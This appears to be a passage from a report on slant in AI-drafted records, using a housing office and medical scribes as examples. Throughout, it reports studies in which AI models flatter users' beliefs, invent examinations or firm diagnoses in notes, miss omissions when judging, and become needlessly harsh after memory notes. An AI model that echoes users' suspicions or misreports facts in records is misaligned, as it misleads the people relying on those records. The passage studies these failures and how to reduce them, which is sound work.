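Without the photographs and readings, an auditor can still catch an unsupported verdict but not an omission. Derived records such as the quarterly summary can't replace them, and a new visit may come too late if someone has repaired the wall.

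Old notes are a risky standard even if people wrote them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed accurate medical notes for an experiment and considered two public collections written by clinicians. They compared 98 of the notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed materially from its transcript. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. Others turned a guess into a fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A stricter or looser comparison would have produced different counts, but an auditor who treated such notes as the truth would be judging new records against a standard that already contains errors.

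### An audit of three AI scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, is an unusually detailed audit of AI-drafted records. The researchers ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations included recorded British ones with actors as patients, American ones, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves.

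An AI model read every note 12 times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first 11 passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one against the transcript, and a third settled their disagreements. Only 618 findings remained, and many of those were duplicates, leaving perhaps 265 distinct errors. At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0–35.6%).

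The scribes had no patient records, which partly explains why they invented names, sexes and dates. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. Other errors are harder to excuse: two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, one note recorded a heart tracing as done when the doctor still had to arrange it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

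The audit measured errors of all kinds, not sycophancy specifically, in notes that no clinician had signed. Fox and colleagues didn't vary what the doctors believed, so they couldn't tell whether the notes followed those beliefs. An invented examination makes a doctor look more thorough, but one product also repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had just given, an error that doesn't flatter the doctor. The audit also had no comparison group of notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether the scribes made the notes worse.

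### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues then compared four ways of reviewing the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. "Strict" reviewers were told to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so. The lenient reviewer was told to keep anything a reasonable person would want corrected before the note went on file.

| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
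|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the review instruction, with the same model, notes and transcripts, raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Neither figure is the true error rate. In small samples, two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 findings they checked, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. The strict panel may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever a checker shows them.

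A figure such as "5% of our notes are slanted" means little unless the department also publishes the instruction its reviewers followed. The department should settle on that instruction before looking at any results. The paired-prompt test offers some protection because reviewers judge both notes in a pair by the same standard, but comparisons can also shift with the instruction. The strict panel upheld the worst product's candidates about four and a half times as often as the best product's. Under the lenient instruction, that ratio fell to 1.2, and two products swapped places in the ranking.

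Strict review is also most likely to reject candidate errors of the kinds that most resemble slant. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving doses and other values, which a reviewer can check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of those involving omissions and 4.5% of those where the note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. Changing "possible leak" to "neglected leak" is an error of the last kind, so an audit that counts only indisputable errors may report little slant in files that contain a lot.

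### Whether an AI can do the checking

A second AI model could check thousands of notes faster than people can, but it may share the fault it is meant to detect. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes. Each pair had an accurate note and a copy with one error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. They then had AI judges compare notes with transcripts, using eight designs that differed in the instructions, the form of the answer and how many times they asked the judge.

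The judges ranked the accurate note above the one with added or altered content 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the other note left out facts, they ranked the accurate one higher only 50–63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The researchers attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the judge to identify as wrong. If an assistant dropped condensation from the inspector's note and the checker didn't notice it was missing, the audit would find no problem.

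A judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It could then catch some omissions without many false alarms. The method that caught the most omissions found 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones. Even this method is of limited use, because among 1,000 notes of which 20 omit something important, it would catch about 7 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 61 accurate notes.

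An auditor can try to work back from the flags to the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate).

With 68 notes flagged out of 1,000, the estimate is (0.068 − 0.062)/(0.369 − 0.062), or about 2%, which is right. But if the false-alarm rate were 5%, the same 68 flags would give an estimate of about 5.6%. The rates also have to come from the department's own notes, because the threshold Fox and colleagues set on their test notes failed on notes from the commercial scribes. So AI flags are more useful for choosing which notes a person should read than for estimating how many are slanted.

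An auditor's wording can also sway AI judges, much as the inspector's remark swayed the assistant. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them judge the same texts under opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. All 14 sometimes contradicted themselves. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 did so least, in just under 6% of cases, while the smallest Llama model did so in 66%. Llama models tended to answer yes, and OpenAI's tended to answer no. An auditor who asks only "Is this note unfair to the landlord?" might therefore count a different number of unfair notes than one who asks whether it is fair. Asking both questions and having a person review contradictory answers would expose some of this inconsistency.

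Judges can disagree widely about what counts as sycophancy. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek labelled 6.67% of responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. Part of the gap was a labelling fault, and part may have come from hedged answers that neither endorsed nor rejected a false premise. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, four judges all agreed on 70% of verdicts. Asking one judge repeatedly won't necessarily help, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated. Each note should also be scored in a fresh session, because an earlier score left in view can influence the next one, a problem that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines.

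AI judges do better when they have reference information to check against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues told their judge whether each user's claim was valid, and it matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. A department could similarly plant notes with a known slant among the real ones and count how many the checker finds.

People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes. Automation bias can affect auditors as well as inspectors, so auditors should write down what the photographs and readings support before they see the note or the AI's opinion of it.

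## What organizations can do and what it costs

An organization can act against any of the five premises, often cheaply. Researchers have tested several ways of making assistants less agreeable, but mostly in short exchanges rather than in record-keeping, so applying their results to a housing office takes some guesswork.

### Asking instead of telling

The easiest remedy is for the inspector to type a question instead of a statement. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, then turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. Three models responded to all 440 versions, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Responses to questions scored close to zero, while responses to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded convinced.

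They then tried three remedies on the statements. By their estimates, telling a model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a higher score to about 54% of their original level. Having the model first rewrite the statement as a question cut the odds to 38%, and having a separate model do the rewriting cut them to 19%.

The inspector could attach her photographs and readings and ask what they establish about the cause of the damp and what they leave open, instead of typing "another neglected leak". This takes almost no extra effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises developers to put the rewriting step in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before a user types anything. But automatic rewriting could discard evidence. If the inspector reports water running from a joint that the landlord had twice promised to fix,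 rewriting her message as "Is the damp due to a leak?" would remove her most important observation.

The benefit may also be small. The median sycophancy score in the study was 1 out of 15, so there was little to remove. The study tested models giving personal advice rather than drafting notes.

It is safer for users to leave their opinion out of a question. Asking a question doesn't help much if the opinion comes with it, and softening the opinion isn't a reliable fix. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users sounded surer, but Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". This may be partly because a model can truthfully agree that either name *might* be better.

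Telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire, as it did for some models tested by Bhalla and Gligorić. They had more success with ten worked examples in which a model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with a confidently worded suggestion, Claude Opus 4.6 had been about 25 times as likely to answer "yes" when the user suggested "yes" as when the user suggested "no". With the examples, it was about equally likely, and its score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against users' suggestions, leaned further against them. The method makes each request longer, and Bhalla and Gligorić tested it on one-word answers.

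Suppliers can also train agreeableness out of a model, but the model may then resist good evidence too. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Three of them became firmer on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those twelve cases they also became worse at correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. In the worst case, a model gave in 33 points less often but corrected itself about 50 points less often. A department that buys a "less sycophantic" assistant should check that it still corrects a note when given new evidence, such as a plumber's report.

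### Making the assistant look for other causes

An assistant could also investigate before it writes. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses mechanical, electrical and plumbing faults. It treats "the pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" as a guess. It keeps a list of possible causes, asks questions whose answers would distinguish between them, and looks for evidence against the cause that currently seems most likely. For the damp wall, it might ask whether the patch gets wetter after rain.

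They tested it on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with an AI model playing the user. An AI grader scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.3 | 0 |
| Compare explanations, then answer | 67.5 | 0 |
| Compare explanations and ask questions | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Full investigation | 79.2 | 5.2 |

Comparing explanations added almost nothing until the model could ask for more information. Telling the assistant to "consider alternatives" might therefore produce a longer note without a better-supported cause. The prompt could still help later readers by keeping condensation in the note as a possible cause. If the full system had always picked its best candidate, it would have scored 89.2 on average, so it often considered a better explanation than the one it chose. A housing department doesn't have to require a single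 final cause, as Marozzo and Liò did.

The evidence on sycophancy is much thinner. The researchers added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten cases. The system's average score fell from 80 to 76, and it adopted the wrong guess twice. They tested no other method this way, so the results can't show that investigating protects a model better than answering directly.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Ten technically trained people who tried the system rated its time efficiency at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for direct answers, though they preferred the system overall. An inspector with six more flats to visit may answer "don't know" to everything, which leaves the assistant with only her original remark.

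### Naming the conflict of interest

In So and Imas's investment experiment, models recommended a larger cut when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. Having the models report to the board or an outside auditor instead of the chief executive roughly halved that extra cut.

So and Imas also kept the chief executive in charge and added one of four instructions. The table gives the results for the four models they could still test. Without an added instruction, these models' extra cut was 9.7 percentage points.

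| Added instruction | Extra cut (points) | Reduction, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An external auditor will review the recommendation | 11.1 | −1.4 (−7.0 to 4.4) |
| Consider all stakeholders, not only your supervisor | 10.3 | −0.6 (−5.7 to 4.6) |
| First identify any conflicts of interest | 7.3 | 2.4 (−3.0 to 7.8) |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence you | 1.9 | 7.8 (3.7 to 11.8) |

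Only the last instruction clearly worked. It also told the models to consider only the company's long-term interests and the merits of the decision, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. So and Imas also collected some of the data months apart, which further weakens the comparison. Rewording the general demand for objectivity, for example as "impartially and without bias", did not remove the effect.

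So and Imas also ran a follow-up in which a memo stated how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research programme. They take the 7.8-point gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor as evidence that the effect persists even when the loss is stated. But when the bonus was at stake, the chief executive's models cut only 0.9 points more, while the auditor's models cut 6.9 points less, which accounts for most of the gap. Stating the loss from a wrong decision in the file may therefore help more than So and Imas suggest. The 7.8-point figure also leaves out one model that showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, and including it lowers the gap to 4.2 points.

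A housing department could give its assistant an equally specific instruction: "The inspector suspects this landlord. Her suspicion is not evidence of the cause." If the department keeps the fines it collects, the instruction could mention that too. An extra sentence is easy to add, but somebody has to know about the conflict to write it. A general prompt won't cover a conflict nobody has noticed, such as a manager's target for the number of enforcement cases.

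### The trouble with asking for harsh criticism

The drafting experiments showed that harsh instructions can distort a report as badly as agreeable ones, so a manager worried about flattery could distort reports in a different way by telling staff to demand ruthless criticism from an assistant. An assistant with a memory may keep following those instructions.

In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, for instance by missing an error in a report. Five Claude models wrote notes about these users for later sessions. Without notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With the notes, four of the five claimed to find them in 46–65%. Notes about users who had asked for kindness made several models miss more mistakes.

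The users' complaints were reasonable, but the models turned them into general rules. About 92% of the notes from users who wanted rigour contained an explicit rule for judging their work. If an inspector once asked for a tougher review of a training exercise, the assistant could later find fault with every landlord in its notes, or with her own sound findings. It is better to ask the assistant which evidence doesn't fit the draft, and to turn memory off for official notes, though it will then forget harmless preferences too.

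### Writing a judgement before reading the draft

Better prompts won't catch everything, so the reviewer matters too. If the inspector writes down what she saw and what she thinks caused it before she opens the draft, she can compare the draft with her own account.

The evidence for having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians who used an AI system after making their own diagnosis scored 82%, and those who used it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI scored 87% alone, so moving toward its answers usually helped. The trial shows that judging first can lower accuracy when the AI is good, but it provides little evidence on whether judging first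 helps when the AI repeats the user's mistake.

People who have already recorded their own judgement still shift toward an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had assessed the same images before gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. Seeing the evidence before the AI's output may help more. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, found that AI summaries influenced readers most when they came before the customer reviews they summarised.

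A written judgement could also preserve uncertainty. In two experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. With access to an AI tool, people almost never declined. An inspector who would have written "cause unknown" in the bedroom may find it harder to do so once she has read a draft that includes a cause.

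This takes perhaps two minutes per note. It fails if the inspector pastes her judgement into the prompt, because the assistant can then agree with it. Software should send the assistant only her observations and store her judgement separately. Even then, comparing the draft with her judgement won't reveal a problem if the draft repeats what she already suspected, but a later reader will know her view.

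### A second reader with the photographs

Someone who doesn't share the inspector's suspicion is more likely to question it. This second reader should start with the photographs and readings, as an auditor would. A reader who starts with the note may only check that it makes sense, and a slanted note usually does.

If inspectors tend to suspect landlords and housing officers tend to suspect tenants, the department could have each group check the other's notes. The two groups may spend time arguing, or they may compromise on a cause that the evidence doesn't support, so they need to be able to leave the cause open.

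Having a second reader check notes against the source material is the most expensive of the routine measures, because it takes a trained person's time for every note covered. It also catches fewer errors than managers might hope. In the experiment mentioned earlier, doctors found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. Second readers who have the source material may do better, but they will add little if they sign forty notes in an afternoon.

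### Keeping suspicion separate from findings

Careless reuse is partly a problem of form design. A database with one box for the cause has nowhere to put a doubt. The inspector's entry could instead look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | Damp on bedroom wall; readings high along the outside wall, normal near the pipes |
| Suspected cause | Neglected leak (inspector's opinion) |
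| Reason for suspicion | Landlord's history of late repairs |
| Not checked | Gutters, inside of wall |
| Established cause | None |

Only the last field should feed the risk score. Medicine has long used a similar division. The SOAP note, which Lawrence Weed developed in the 1960s, separates what the patient reports and what the doctor observes from the doctor's assessment and plan. After misjudging Iraq's weapons programs, American intelligence agencies adopted standards that require analysts to distinguish evidence from judgement and explain their uncertainty. Neither precedent proves that separate fields would reduce slant in a housing file.

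Separate fields make notes slower to write and may require changes to old software. They can also fail without anyone noticing. If an assistant fills in all five fields from the phrase "another neglected leak", the form will be neater but no more accurate. An inspector who learns that the score ignores suspicions may also start recording them as established so that someone will act.

Records derived from inspection reports have to keep suspected neglect separate from established neglect. A quarterly summary could report neglect as established in 12 cases, suspected in 30 and unknown in 58, instead of combining the first two as 42 cases of neglect. A risk score could weight each suspicion by its probability, so that three suspicions that are each 40% likely to be right add 1.2 cases rather than 3. But the 40% would be the inspector's estimate, which could be slanted, and a figure like 1.2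 could look more scientific than it is.

### Correcting the copies

Correcting the inspector's note after a plumber finds a blocked gutter doesn't change the database entry, the quarterly summary, the risk score or any warning letter. Retracted scientific papers pose the same problem. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found in 2021 that only about 5% of the passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction mentioned the retraction.

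A department can do better by recording links between documents as it creates them. When someone withdraws a finding, the software should keep the old version, mark it as withdrawn, list everything derived from it and recalculate the score. Staff then have to tell anyone who received the letter. For personal data, British and European data protection law already requires organizations to tell recipients about a correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

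Links are much easier to create with each record than to reconstruct years later. They don't cover a paragraph that someone copied by hand or a colleague's memory that this landlord is "a bad one", and they don't make it easy to remove a finding from a model that has trained on it. The department should therefore mark AI-drafted notes when it creates them, so that it can limit their share of any training data. In the experiments on retraining, mixing in real data slowed the models' decline. But if assistants draft nine notes in ten, excluding them all leaves very little to train on, and the notes people wrote themselves have their own biases.

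### Dissent, real and appointed

When a committee meets to decide whether a landlord should lose his licence, its members can write down their views before anyone speaks. This stops the chair's opinion from influencing the others too early, but only if they form their views from different material. If they all first read a briefing drafted to suit the chair, each of them will probably write a version of that briefing.

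Initial disagreement can help a group decide well even when no member is right. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among job candidates, with the relevant facts spread across the members. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement chose correctly more often, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate.

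When a committee agrees, its chair might appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed did more to stimulate original thinking and better solutions than appointed advocates did. Appointed advocates could also lead people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Nemeth's explanation is that people know the advocate is playing a role, so they have less reason to reconsider. An appointed critic may still be better than none, since Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

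An AI critic is an extreme case of an appointed devil's advocate, because everyone knows that somebody told it to object and it risks nothing by objecting. Nobody seems to have tested whether Nemeth's finding applies to AI critics. If it does, committee members may listen politely to the AI and leave more confident than before. The chair may also feel that the committee has heard the other side.

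But sincerity matters less when the committee is missing facts. An AI critic that finds the normal readings near the pipes is useful even if nobody thinks it is sincere. It needs the source material to find them, because with only the chair's briefing it can do little more than argue. The critic's instructions also matter. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) altered the internal activity of a Qwen model to give it different personas, then tested it on 16 true and false claims. The sceptic and judge personas got all 16 right, but the devil's advocate left three unresolved. The test was tiny, but the result fits with asking an AI for evidence the committee has overlooked rather than for opposition.

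The simplest way to get sincere dissent is to invite someone who already disagrees. In the housing case, that could be the officer who has dealt with this landlord for years and thinks he is slow but honest. She may be wrong, and the meeting will take longer. She also has to be able to disagree with the chair without harming her career, which software can't ensure.

### Which measures reduce slant most

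The table uses the reuse formula from earlier, *s*/(1 − *r*), to roughly compare the effects of different measures, assuming they work as described. It starts from a slant of 10 points, which is where slant levels off when fresh slant (*s*) is 2 points a round and carry-over (*r*) is 0.8.

| Change | Slant after three rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Second readers remove a third of fresh slant | 8.4 | 6.7 |
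| Better prompts halve fresh slant | 7.6 | 5 |
| Staff remeasure a random quarter of cases each round | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Separate fields and source checks cut carry-over to 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Fresh slant and carry-over both halve | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Under the assumed numbers, cutting carry-over reduces slant more than halving fresh slant does, and it works sooner because it also clears out old slant. Halving carry-over has the larger effect only when carry-over starts above two-thirds. If carry-over starts at 0.5, slant levels off at 4 points. Halving fresh slant lowers that level to 2, while halving carry-over lowers it only to 2.7.

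The formula also leaves out cost and difficulty. Changing a prompt might take an afternoon, but halving carry-over could require new software and years of persuading people to open old photographs. No one has shown that any of these measures would achieve the reductions in the table. A department should probably fix its prompts first, because that is quick, and use the paired-prompt test to check whether the change worked.

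### A scheme for the housing office

Suppose the office produces 1,000 notes a month and a second reader needs 15 minutes for each. Checking every note would take 250 hours, more than one full-time job. The office could concentrate its effort on notes that blame someone and affect what happens next. The numbers in this scheme are invented:

| Records | Notes a month | Measure | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
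| All notes | 1,000 | Open question to the assistant, separate fields, AI label; about 2 extra minutes each | 33 |
| Notes that blame a landlord or tenant and feed a score or penalty | 150 | Second reader checks the source material | 38 |
| Cases that could cost someone a licence or a home | 10 | Second reader, fresh measurements and independent written views; 4 hours each | 40 |
| Everything else | 840 | Second reader redrafts a random 5% | 11 |

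The total is about 122 hours. The largest saving comes from the 840 notes that mostly skip the second reader. They include appointment letters, lists of readings, and repair requests that the office would handle in the same way whatever the cause. Catching a slanted adjective in one of these notes doesn't justify fifteen minutes of review. The random sample is needed because some of them will turn out to matter, and because a note that wrongly records "cause unknown" could hide neglect. At 42 notes a month, the sample would reach 149 records, the number in the earlier audit example, in under four months.

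The second reader has to check findings against tenants as carefully as findings against landlords, or the corrections themselves will slant the files.

The office can also move a note up a level later. If someone wants to use an old, unchecked note as evidence in a licensing case, the office should check it then, which it can do only if it kept the photographs. None of this should delay repairs. The tenant needs a dry wall whoever is at fault, and the office can order the work without deciding who that is.
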